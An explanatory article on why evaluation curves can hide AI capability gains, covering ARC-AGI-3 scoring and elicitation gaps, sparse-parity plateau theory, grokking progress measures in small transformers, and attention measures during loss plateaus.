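# Detecting AI capability gains that standard evaluation curves do not show

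## What an evaluation curve measures and how progress can escape it

An evaluation curve plots an AI model's score on a test against the length of its training, its size, or the computing power used to train it. Developers and safety evaluators use these curves to judge what a model can do and to predict what the next one will do. Prediction is fairly easy while the curve climbs, but it gets hard on a plateau, a stretch with no visible improvement, because a model that is learning nothing about a task can produce the same flat line as one that is slowly getting closer to being able to do it. Hidden progress is change that brings an ability closer without showing on the curve being used.

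### A benchmark that left its floor

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is a fixed set of 135 small turn-based puzzle games. A player sees a grid of colored cells, has a handful of possible actions and gets no instructions, so they have to work out the rules and even the goal by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that people could solve every game, while four leading models scored between 0.10% and 0.50% at the benchmark's release in March 2026. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the Foundation's standard setup (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Most of the increase came over one summer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was at 7.78% on July 9 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was at 30.16% on July 24 (ARC Prize, *Results*), and GPT-6 Astra was at 62.7% in September (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

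Was anything building up below the floor in the spring? The scores can't settle it, because the scoring rule throws so much away. Each game has several levels, and an unfinished level counts for nothing. For a finished level, let *h* be the number of actions a strong human tester needed and *a* the number the model used. The level's score is then

S = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

so a model that takes ten times as many actions as the human gets 1%, not 10%. A game's score is a weighted average of its levels; with five levels, the opening one has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. The test also cuts a run off once the model has spent about five times the human number of actions on a level. A model that finished the opening level of every game, each time on the last permitted action, would therefore score roughly (1/5)² × 1/15, or 0.27%. That lies between the release scores of OpenAI's GPT 5.4 (0.20%)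 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.40%). A model that worked out most of the rules of every game and finished no level would score zero.

Scores this low are also noisy. Random play sometimes completes an opening level, which the Foundation accepts by design. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the previous benchmark in the series, treats any score under 5% as probably noise.

Recorded games contain information that the scores leave out. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had noticed by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. It never combined the two into a plan, and it scored 0%. In another game, the same model finished the first level in 37 actions with a wrong theory of what clicking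 did, then got stuck on the next level, where the theory no longer worked. The score therefore gave no credit for the correct discoveries in the first game but did reward a lucky success in the second. Still, two models from about the same time can't establish a trend. Showing a build-up would require counting such partial discoveries across a series of models and finding that the count rose before the score did.

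Part of the ability was also already there, but the test setup hid it. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% when researchers gave it a handcrafted harness, the software that relays the game to the model and the model's moves back. In another game, the same harness left it at 0.0%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games after a milder change, which let it keep its private reasoning between moves and summarize old history instead of losing it. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize itself found a similar gap. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features and 62.7% without them. These gaps come from differences in elicitation, the effort spent on bringing out what a model can do. Hidden progress is a different problem, because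 the model does not yet have the ability, but the two can look alike from outside.

### How a network learns, and where the scores come from

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) presents the standard learning setup as a source of examples, each pairing an input *x* with a correct output *y*; a class of functions to choose from, here those given by all possible settings of the weights; and a loss, a formula that measures how far the network's output is from *y*. The weights start out random. At each training step, a program runs some examples through the network, calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Training repeats this step a great many times.

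A language model learns from text by predicting each token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the ones before it. For each prediction, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a *p* of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a *p* of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The log-probability is the same number without the minus sign, so it rises toward zero as the model improves.

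Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. They change with each input, while a trained model's weights stay fixed. Most current language models are transformers, which have many layers, each containing attention heads. An attention head is a small component that, at each token, gives some earlier tokens more weight than others and carries information forward mainly from those. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Running the same test on successive checkpoints produces an evaluation curve over training time.

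Converting probabilities to accuracy loses information. On a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can take the option the model gives the highest probability and mark it right or wrong. With four options, blind guessing gets 25%, the chance level. On an open question, the model writes its answer token by token, and an exact-match score counts the answer only if every token is right. The probability of a fully correct answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

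Suppose that over four checkpoints the probability of a correct one-token answer rises from 1% to 10% to 40% to 60%, and that a wrong answer still has 45% at the third checkpoint. An evaluation that scores only the most probable answer marks the model wrong at the first three checkpoints and right at the fourth. The loss on the correct token falls from 4.6 to 2.3 to 0.9 to 0.5. About nine-tenths of that drop occurs by the third checkpoint, when the model is still marked wrong.

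### One model over time, or many models by size

Two very different kinds of plot can show a flat curve followed by a jump. One kind follows a single model through training, which produces each checkpoint by making small changes to the weights of the previous one. If an ability appears at step 50,000, a researcher can therefore look for its beginnings in the checkpoint from step 40,000.

Other plots compare separate models of different sizes. Each model usually starts from its own random weights, so nothing literally builds up from the smaller models to the larger ones. Some quantity can still rise steadily from model to model while the score stays at chance. The most widely used definition of emergence applies to this kind of plot. Jason Wei and colleagues, quoted in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), call an ability emergent if larger models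 have it and smaller ones lack it, and add that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Whether such jumps are real or come from the choice of metric has long been disputed. "Emergence" also refers to abilities that appear suddenly during one model's training, and much of the confusion starts with these two uses of the word.

Findings about how an ability develops during training don't automatically apply across model sizes, or the reverse. A researcher may watch a mechanism form gradually inside a small network and still not know whether the next, larger network will have the ability. Conversely, ten models of increasing size could show a smooth trend in their final scores even if each learned the skill in a sudden step. A plot against compute can show either kind of change, since compute grows with both training length and model size. The ARC-AGI-3 scores show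 neither, because they are arranged in order of release and come from several companies' models, which differ in more than size.

### Three ways for progress to escape the curve

A score with a threshold doesn't show improvement below that threshold. In the example of the one-token answer, the probability rose from 1% to 40% while the score stayed at zero. The remedy is to grade the same task more finely, for example by the log-probability of the right answer or the share of a thousand attempts that succeed. For ARC-AGI-3, the measure could be the number of rules a model has worked out. This usually takes little extra effort, but a graded measure can rise even when the ability being tested hasn't improved. A model that still can't add will give the right answer to a sum more probability than before if it has learned only that the answer is a number.

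Sometimes even a graded score barely moves because it averages over a lot of material. Suppose one token in 10,000 of a test text is the result of a sum, and the model learns to add, so the loss on those tokens falls from 4 to 1. The average loss falls by only 0.0003, too little to notice on a plot. Changes can also cancel out. Berti and colleagues discuss tasks of differing difficulty where, as models grow, performance follows a U-shaped curve in some cases and an inverted U in others, so the total looks stagnant. Finer grading does not help with this. The evaluator has to split the data and draw a separate curve for each part, which requires some idea of which part to watch. A big test set has very many possible subsets, and anyone who searches through enough of them will find one that is rising by chance.

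A network can also make progress that changes its weights but leaves its outputs almost untouched. A task may need two components, with the one the network builds first being useless until the other exists. In sparse parity, a puzzle for which theorists can prove that this kind of progress happens, the weights slowly single out the relevant inputs while the answers remain close to coin flips. Regrading or splitting such answers recovers very little because they contain very little information about the progress, so researchers have to measure the weights or activations. They might compute a progress measure, a number that tracks a particular mechanism as it forms, or train a probe, a small classifier that reads some piece of information off the activations.

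Such work belongs to interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as an attempt to find out what a model has learned and what makes it act the way it does, whereas other methods look only at its outputs. They also describe an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what anyone understands about how they do it. That gap limits the remedy because researchers need to know roughly what a mechanism will look like to measure it while it forms, and often they can learn this only by studying a model that already has the ability.

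A flat accuracy curve doesn't show which of these is happening, if any. The natural first step is to regrade with log-probability. But if that curve is also flat, it gives no evidence about a small slice of the data and little evidence about the weights.

### What an early warning has to deliver

After an ability has appeared, it is easy to search earlier checkpoints for some number that had been rising. A warning is a prediction, recorded in advance, that an ability will arrive by about a certain point because some quantity has passed a certain value. Such predictions can fail. Before the launch of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that AI might need many more actions than people even in games that it solved. GPT-6 Astra, running with OpenAI's memory features, then used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize now describes a "binary-like pattern", in which a leading model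 that has learned a game's mechanics generally plays it about as efficiently as people do. This probably made the curve steeper, since the score depends on both completion and efficiency, and models achieved both together.

The warning must also come early enough to be useful. Researchers measure this lead time in steps or compute within a training run, but calendar time is enough for public model releases. There, the curve itself gave little warning. GPT-6 was released 55 days after GPT-5.6 scored 7.78%, and its Astra version scored 62.7%.

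False alarms are harder to count than successes. Someone might have proposed, for example, that a model scoring above 80% on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles is about to do well on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize lists 19 entries from July to November 2026 with scores on both tests. Of the eleven that score above 80% on ARC-AGI-2, nine score at least 30% on ARC-AGI-3. The other eight entries all score about 10% or less on ARC-AGI-3. The rule fits these results fairly well, with two false alarms among ten low scorers, but a threshold chosen after seeing the scores predicts nothing. The lead time is also zero, since both scores belong to the same model, and the list mixes test setups. Even the number of false alarms is debatable. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small is a clear one so far, with 81.7% on the older test and 2.55% on the newer. GPT-5.6, with 92.5% and 7.78%, is a false alarm if the rule is about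 that model, but a success if it is about OpenAI's next one.

The false-alarm rate matters so much because most plateaus may never end in the ability. If one in twenty does, a sign that appears in all of those and in a fifth of the rest will give 5 correct alarms and 19 false ones per hundred plateaus. Researchers need runs in which the ability never appeared to estimate the false-alarm rate, and a study that starts from an ability that did appear includes no such runs.

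## Sparse parity, where progress during a plateau can be proved

In the (*n*, *k*)-parity task, a learner sees strings of *n* bits, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each string's label is the product of *k* of its bits, so it is −1 when an odd number of those bits are −1. The learner has to find which *k* bits determine the label. The parity is sparse because *k* is much smaller than *n*. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, chose this task to study plateaus because theorists already knew how hard it is, and because it is simple enough to calculate how the weights change while the score stays flat.

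### Why a nearly correct guess earns nothing

Suppose the label is *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄ and a learner guesses *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₅, which has three of the four bits correct. Multiplying the guess by the label gives *x*₄*x*₅, because the square of any bit is 1. This product is +1 when the guess is right, which happens on exactly half of all inputs. A guess with no correct bits is also right half the time. With *n* = 30 and *k* = 4, there are 27,405 possible sets of bits, and the 27,404 wrong ones all have the same accuracy.

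The statistical query model turns this into a lower bound. In this model, each query returns the average of some function of the input and label, accurate to within a tolerance τ, and the learner has no access to individual examples. One query can separate only about 1/τ² candidate sets from the rest, so a learner that makes *T* queries needs *T*/τ² to be at least of order *n*ᵏ. At a constant tolerance, that is hardly better than trying every set. Gradient descent roughly fits the model, since each step uses an average over a batch of examples.

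In principle, on the order of *k* log *n* examples are enough to identify the set, and if the labels contain no errors, a computer can find it quickly by solving linear equations. This method fails when the labels contain random errors. According to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), no known algorithm learns a noisy sparse parity in time whose exponent grows more slowly than *k*. The lower bound also applies less directly to real training than it seems to. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, point out that it assumes worst-case errors in the averages, whereas the errors in training are random. It also guarantees only that some parity is hard for each algorithm to learn, so it doesn't establish how hard any particular parity is.

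### Long plateaus and sudden success

Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of small network on the task. Six were ordinary two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons. Eight had a single neuron with an unusual response curve, such as a sine wave, and one, the PolyNet, multiplied *k* weighted sums of the inputs together. The inputs had 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which 2, 3 or 4 determined the answer. Each network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on a fresh batch of random examples at every step, so it could not succeed by memorizing.

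All 15 learned the task with batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three kinds of random starting weights and three loss functions. For every combination, with at least one of four step sizes, at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy on 8,192 test examples within 100,000 steps. A small transformer and networks with the minimum number of neurons also succeeded, but only with batches of 16 or more.

In almost all the runs, accuracy stayed near 50% for most of training and then rose quickly. The exceptions were two-layer networks with 100 or 1,000 neurons and a polynomial response curve, whose error fell steadily from the beginning. So the plateau depends on both the task and the network. Networks trained on a limited set of reused examples, instead of fresh ones, also showed grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples long before it can handle new ones.

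Blind search would also produce a flat curve and then a jump, but Barak and colleagues found evidence against it. In a blind search, the weights change randomly until they happen to reach the answer, with no progress building up beforehand. Because such a search has no memory, its chance of success is the same at every step, which makes the first step the single most likely time to finish. In a million runs, Barak and colleagues saw no successes near the start. When they restarted training from the same initial weights with different random examples, the loss curves were similar, so most of the variation between runs was already fixed before training began. On small tasks, the time to success grew roughly as a power of *n*, with an exponent proportional to *k*, whereas a random search over the weights should take time exponential in *n*, whatever *k* is.

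A further test varied the number of neurons. If each neuron searched on its own, a network with a thousand times as many should finish about a thousand times sooner. Instead, the time leveled off as the researchers increased the number to 3 million. This result depends on the setup. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) started with neurons connected to only a few inputs each. Extra neurons did act as a parallel search there, because more of them happened to begin with useful connections. In *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (2024), larger networks also learned faster on a task where six of 100 bits mattered. Luck can therefore contribute to learning, but it doesn't explain the original runs.

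### What the gradient contains

The explanation lies in the gradient, the list of slopes (one for each weight) that training follows downhill. Take a single neuron that outputs its weighted sum *w*·*x* if that is positive and zero otherwise, a design known as a ReLU. Let the loss be minus the label times the output, which falls as the two agree more. The average slope for weight *i* is then

*g*ᵢ = −E[*y* · *x*ᵢ · on(*x*)]

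where E is the average over all inputs, *y* is the label, and on(*x*) is 1 when the weighted sum is positive and 0 when it isn't.

If bit *i* is relevant, *x*ᵢ cancels its own copy in *y*, so *y* · *x*ᵢ is the product of the other *k*−1 relevant bits. If it is irrelevant, nothing cancels, and *y* · *x*ᵢ is a product of *k*+1 bits. Each slope therefore measures how strongly the neuron's on-off pattern correlates with the parity of *k*−1 or *k*+1 bits. Such a correlation is a Fourier coefficient, and its order is the number of bits in the product. A Fourier gap of size γ exists when the absolute value of every coefficient for the relevant set minus one bit exceeds that of every coefficient for the relevant set plus one bit by at least γ. Given a gap, the *k* largest slopes belong to the *k* relevant bits.

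When all weights start at 1, the neuron is on whenever most of the bits are +1, and exact formulas exist for the Fourier coefficients of a majority vote. For odd *n* and even *k*, the relevant slopes are (*n*−*k*)/(*k*−1) times as large as the irrelevant ones. With *n* = 51 and *k* = 4, that works out at about 0.00115 against 0.00007. Both are tiny, and random sampling easily drowns them, since an average over *N* examples has an error of around 1/√*N*. Telling the two groups apart takes a number of examples of order *n*ᵏ⁻¹, up to logarithmic factors, which means several million here. (For odd *k*, the majority vote's coefficients of order *k*−1 and *k*+1 are all zero, so the neuron needs a bias, a constant added to its weighted sum.)

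Someone with a large enough batch could therefore identify the relevant bits from the first gradient, while the network's accuracy is still 50%. With small batches, each step pushes every relevant weight slightly in a consistent direction and adds random noise. Over *t* steps, the total push grows in proportion to *t* but the noise grows only in proportion to √*t*, so the relevant weights eventually outgrow the others. In networks with a sine-wave neuron, Barak and colleagues found that the gap itself also widened during training, which their theory does not explain.

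They proved that a two-layer ReLU network can learn parity in this way, but only for even *k*, with starting weights of exactly +1 or −1 and batches of order *n*ᵏ. With batches that large, the relevant bits stand out after one step. They needed a simpler network to prove something about a long plateau.

### A plateau calculated by hand

The disjoint PolyNet splits the inputs into *k* blocks of *m* bits, with one relevant bit in each. It takes a weighted sum of each block and multiplies the *k* sums together, and the sign of the result is its answer. Barak and colleagues studied it under gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps and exact average slopes. Let T(ε) be the time at which the error first falls to ε. Their plateau theorem is that for *k* of at least 3,

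T(0.49) / T(0) ≥ 1 − O(*m*^(1−*k*/2))

As the blocks get longer, the share of training time that passes before the network reaches even 51% accuracy approaches 100%. The theorem requires the product of the relevant starting weights to be positive, which is true of half of all random starts.

A case with *k* = 4 and blocks of 100 bits, where every weight starts at 1, can be worked out in full. In the average slope for an irrelevant weight, the irrelevant bit is +1 as often as −1 and nothing cancels it, so the slope is zero and the weight stays at 1. For a relevant weight, the slope comes out as the product of the relevant weights in the other three blocks. All four relevant weights start out equal and stay equal, so if *w* is their common value,

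d*w*/d*t* = *w*³, and therefore *w* = 1/√(1−2*t*)

The weight becomes infinite at *t* = 1/2, the blow-up time. At 75% of that time, *w* = 1/√0.25 = 2, and at 99% it is 1/√0.01 = 10.

To get the accuracy, let *R* be the sum of the 99 irrelevant bits in one block. It acts as noise, with a typical size of √99, or about 10. The block's sum has the wrong sign only when *R* points the wrong way and outweighs *w*. If that has probability *p*, the whole answer is right whenever an even number of blocks are wrong, and the chance of this is

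accuracy = ½ + ½(1−2*p*)⁴

Here 1−2*p* is the probability that *R* is smaller in magnitude than *w*. For *w* = 2, this probability is 0.159 and its fourth power is 0.00064, so the accuracy is 50.03%. For *w* = 10, the probability is 0.685 and its fourth power is 0.22, so the accuracy is 61%.

| Share of blow-up time | Relevant weight | Blocks with the right sign | Accuracy of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
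| 0% | 1 | 54% | 50.00% |
| 50% | 1.41 | 58% | 50.03% |
| 75% | 2 | 58% | 50.03% |
| 90% | 3.16 | 66% | 50.47% |
| 99% | 10 | 84% | 61.0% |
| 99.9% | 31.6 | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The fourth power hides the progress. By 90% of the blow-up time, each block has the right sign about two-thirds of the time, but the answer depends on all four blocks. The accuracy curve is even flatter than the theorem requires. *R* is always odd, so accuracy cannot change while *w* is between 1 and 3, and *w* stays in that range until 89% of the blow-up time. With random starting weights, accuracy would rise slowly instead. The network passes 51% accuracy at 96% of the blow-up time.

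Barak and colleagues also proved that the disjoint PolyNet learns under ordinary SGD, even with one example per step, if the step size follows a suitable schedule. But the number of steps in their guarantee grows roughly as *m*²ᵏ⁻¹ and exceeds 10¹⁷ for this example, so the proof shows that training eventually succeeds but can't be used to predict when.

### Measuring the weights or regrading the answers

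To follow progress during the plateau, Barak and colleagues propose weight movement, the largest change in any single weight since the start:

ρ = maxᵢ |*w*ᵢ(*t*) − *w*ᵢ(0)|

In the example, this measure is *w* − 1. It reaches 0.41 halfway to the blow-up, 1 at the 75% mark and 9 at the 99% mark. Computing it doesn't require knowing which bits are relevant, but the researchers chose it after working out how the network learns. Noise alone also makes weights drift, even when there is nothing to learn. In the researchers' plots, the measure visibly differs between networks trained on parity labels and networks trained on noise while the loss is still flat. But they didn't set an alarm threshold or use the measure to predict when a run would succeed, and its false-alarm rate is unknown.

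Grading the answers by probability reveals almost none of the network's progress here, although it would be easier. If an evaluator converts the PolyNet's output into a probability using the best possible scaling, the log loss is 0.693146 at 75% of the blow-up time and 0.69311 at 90%, compared with 0.693147 for a coin flip.

The graded score, which is the correlation between output and label, is somewhat more sensitive than accuracy. At the 75% mark, an evaluator would need about 440,000 test examples just to bring the score's sampling error down to the size of its improvement, compared with about 2.4 million for accuracy. Barak and colleagues used 8,192 test examples, far too few for either measure. The loss that the network is minimizing falls from −1 to −16 over this period, but its sampling error on 8,192 examples would be about 117.

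### How far the result reaches

The main experiments used at most 30 bits. On larger tasks, training with a fixed step size took longer than predicted by the power law relating training time to *n* and *k*.

Later work showed that the length of the plateau depends heavily on the training method. In *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024), Kou, Gu and colleagues proved that a method using only the signs of the larger slopes can solve the task in order log *n* steps. It needs batches of order *n*ᵏ⁻¹, starting weights of +1 or −1, and a response curve designed for the particular *k*. It uses about *n*ᵏ⁻¹ examples in total, which matches the statistical query bound up to logarithmic factors, while the guarantee of Barak and colleagues required about *n*ᵏ⁺¹. In *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025), a modified optimizer ended the plateau after only a few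 passes through the data. A lead time counted in training steps would therefore be hard to interpret without the batch size and the optimizer.

In *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) derived a trade-off between the size of a network and the length of its plateau. They define effective width as roughly the number of distinct features that the neurons compute, since many neurons may be near copies. Under their assumptions, effective width times the number of training examples must reach about *n*ᵏ⁻¹ before the relevant bits become detectable in the gradient. A network whose neurons compute more varied features therefore needs fewer examples. Their experiments roughly agree, but only go up to 11 bits with *k* = 3. The argument also treats the features as nearly fixed while evidence accumulates, and they leave open whether ordinary SGD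 follows the same rule.

The starting weights impose a harder limit. Most networks start from weights drawn from a bell curve, not from exact +1s and −1s. Shoshani and Shamir proved that, with such weights, the typical slopes of a two-layer ReLU network shrink exponentially as the number of relevant bits grows, whereas those of a majority vote shrink much more slowly. Under gradient descent with added noise, the weights then move almost as in a random walk, and the network learns nothing meaningful unless it trains for exponentially many steps. Some plateaus therefore contain practically no progress, although with ordinary settings the theorem applies only to parities of hundreds of bits, so it is consistent with the successes at *k* = 4.

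Sparse parity is hard partly because its inputs are perfectly balanced. If each bit averaged 0.5 instead of 0, each of the four relevant bits in a four-bit parity would have a covariance of about 0.09 with the label, while irrelevant bits would still have none. *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) proves that, with random biases of this kind, a two-layer network can learn any function of a fixed number of bits from about *n*² examples, apart from logarithmic factors, so the exponent no longer grows with *k*. Real data is rarely perfectly balanced, which gives partial solutions a better chance of showing up in the loss.

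Theorists have had some success at predicting whether or when a plateau will end. The model in *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) closely matches how much data a network needs to learn sparse parity at different noise levels, and therefore which runs succeed. To predict timing, *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs* (Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon, 2026) replaces a standard two-layer network with a few equations in which weights multiply one another, much as in the PolyNet. The equations roughly predicted when the loss would drop as real networks learned simple polynomials, including targets that networks learn in several steps with a plateau before each. The predictions are less accurate when individual neurons specialize heavily in particular inputs. The equations also require the target function, so a forecaster would have to know in advance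 exactly what the network will learn.

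## Grokking and loss plateaus in small trained networks

A network on the parity plateau does no better on its training examples than on new ones. In grokking, by contrast, a network succeeds on its training examples long before it succeeds on held-out test examples. Parity networks also showed grokking when they reused a limited set of examples.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first described this delayed generalization in *Grokking*, using small transformers that filled in tables of arithmetic. One table was for division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. The network trained on half the entries, with each number represented by an abstract symbol. It got nearly all of those entries right within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half barely moved until step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000.

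Grading by probability would have been even more misleading. The loss on held-out entries rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, probably because the network was growing more confident in wrong answers. On some tables, networks failed to generalize. On *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, they memorized their training entries but had found no pattern after 100,000 steps, even with 95% of the table to learn from. The division run would also have looked like a failure at 100,000 steps.

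### An algorithm recovered from the weights

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using the same 30% of the 12,769 possible sums at every step. They applied weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so weights stay large only if training on the task keeps restoring them.

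The trained network turns addition into rotation. For a frequency *k*, let *w* = 2π*k*/113, so that each number *a* corresponds to an angle *wa* on a circle. The embedding, the table that converts each input symbol into a list of numbers, supplies the sines and cosines of *wa* and *wb*. The attention layer and the layer of neurons after it (the MLP) then combine them using the school identities

cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

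sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

For each candidate answer *c*, the output layer sums cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) over several frequencies *w*. The sum is the candidate's logit, the score that the network converts into a probability. When *c* is correct, each angle is a whole number of turns, so every cosine equals 1.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the right answer would barely outscore some wrong ones. The main network used *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With *k* = 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, and the right answer scores 1. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the same two answers score about 1.4 and 5.

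Strong evidence supports this reading. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the logits, and replacing the logits with that sum lowers test loss. Deleting the corresponding directions from the MLP's activations raises the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from assigning equal probability to all 113 answers.

Nanda and colleagues then used the algorithm to study how the network changed during training. Each of their two progress measures is the loss of an edited version of the network. The editing begins with a Fourier transform, which writes the logits for all 113 × 113 input pairs as a sum of waves in *a* and *b*.

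Restricted loss is the loss after setting everything to zero except the constant term and the waves that make up cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) and sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) at the five key frequencies. It falls as the rotation algorithm becomes able to do the task alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after deleting only the key frequencies. It rises as the network comes to rely on the algorithm instead of memorized answers, which are spread over many waves and mostly survive the deletion.

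| Phase | Training steps | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular computation. Training loss and test loss both stayed flat during the 8,000 steps in which the circuit formed. Test performance jumped afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorized answers that had been interfering with the circuit's algorithm on new inputs.

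As a warning, though, the measures have a serious defect: Nanda and colleagues built them from the finished circuit. Four runs with other random starting weights settled on three or four frequencies each, and not the same ones, so someone watching a new run wouldn't know which waves to keep. The other runs also memorized by about step 1,400 but grokked at different times. Nanda and colleagues say that they have no threshold for predicting when the jump will come. (Later attempts to forecast grokking time use other signals.)

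Evidence on false alarms is limited. In one run without weight decay, which never grokked, a variant of excluded loss correctly did not rise. The sum of squared weights, which anyone can compute without understanding the circuit, fell smoothly during circuit formation. But weight decay should lower that sum in any network whose training loss is near zero, whether or not the network is about to gain an ability.

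### Two circuits in competition

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that a network can start to generalize after it has learned to answer every training example correctly because it contains two circuits, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. The generalizing circuit forms more slowly than the memorizing one but is more efficient, meaning that it produces equally large logits with smaller weights. Once both exist, training can reduce the sum of the loss and the penalty on large weights by strengthening the generalizing circuit and letting the memorizing one shrink.

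Varma and colleagues reproduced the delayed fall in test loss seen in grokking in a simulation that used two adjustable lookup tables in place of circuits. Test loss never fell when they made the generalizing table less efficient, and it fell immediately when they let both tables learn equally fast.

The theory also predicts how training set size affects grokking. A memorizing circuit must store each new example, so its efficiency falls as the training set grows, while a generalizing circuit handles new examples without storing anything more. At some critical size the two are equally efficient. A network that has already grokked should therefore lose the ability to generalize if it trains further on a set well below that size, and a network trained near the critical size may end up with a mixture of the two circuits. Varma and colleagues predicted both effects before observing them. In one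 mixed case, test accuracy rose late but stopped at 83%. Most accounts of plateaus have a weaker predictive record, but the critical size helps predict only whether a plateau will end, not when.

Weight decay can't fully explain grokking, either. Power and colleagues' million-step run used none. Nanda and colleagues' networks failed to grok without some form of regularization (any technique that discourages complicated solutions), though randomly switching off neurons sometimes worked as well as weight decay. They speculate that sudden instabilities in some training runs have an unintended regularizing effect.

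There are other possible explanations for grokking, and *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) describes two. In one, by Kumar and colleagues, the network at first stays close to a restricted kind of learning that picks up only the smoothest patterns, and leaves it late. In the other, by Zhou and colleagues, the training and test data differ in their mix of smooth and rapidly varying patterns, and test accuracy improves only once the network learns the rapidly varying ones. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, emphasize the overall size of the weights. They used this idea to induce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic-like data. These explanations overlap, and small networks may well grok for more than one reason.

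### A plateau with nothing to memorize

Sudden improvement can occur without the limited supply of examples needed for a gap between training and test scores. When Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer on five-digit addition with new random sums at every step, the training and test curves coincided, but the loss still fell abruptly several times as the network learned one digit of the answer after another. One drop was not visible in the average loss because it overlapped with the end of another.

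Gopalani and Hu (2025) studied this kind of plateau in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*. Their main task is a moving-window sum. The input is 16 numbers, each from 1 to 16. The first output copies the first input, and each later output is the sum of the current and previous inputs, modulo 17. For example, an input beginning 5, 9, 14 gives an output beginning 5, 14, 6. They trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on 256 new sequences per step, without weight decay. Its loss hardly moved between about steps 50 and 150, then fell sharply.

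To do the task, the head must take information from the right places: from the first input for the first output, and from two neighboring inputs for each of the others. Let Ω be the set of these correct pairs of positions, and let *A*ᵢⱼ be the attention score given to position *j* when the model computes the output at position *i*. The attention progress measure is

APM = Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎∈Ω |*A*ᵢⱼ| / Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ |*A*ᵢⱼ|

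or the share of all attention that lands where it should. (The absolute values are there because the scores in this simplified form of attention can be negative.) It rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over training, and much of the climb took place while the loss was flat. Unlike the key frequencies for modular addition, Ω follows from the definition of the task, so a researcher could write it down before training. This still requires knowing how the model ought to solve the problem.

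During the plateau, the model had a partial solution that copied the first number correctly but failed on the rest. It also repeated itself, and within about 50 training steps, roughly 80% of its output tokens matched the token that followed. The hidden states, the lists of activations from which the model computes its outputs, had become almost identical in direction. Their average cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) reached about 0.95, excluding the position the model could already solve.

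Both the repetition and the similarity began to decline before the loss dropped. Repetition is especially interesting because an evaluator can count it without examining the model's internals. But its form varies by task. When Gopalani and Hu trained a model on running totals, consecutive repeats did not increase noticeably. Instead, the model used only a few distinct tokens, so its outputs had low entropy, a measure of how varied they are.

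The evidence so far is correlational, and something other than attention might have caused the plateau. To test this, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention scores at the correct positions by a constant during training. A factor of 10 from the first step made the model learn faster, and the similarity of its hidden states peaked briefly at about 0.6. Factors of 0.5 and 0.2 reduced attention to the correct positions and prolonged the plateau.

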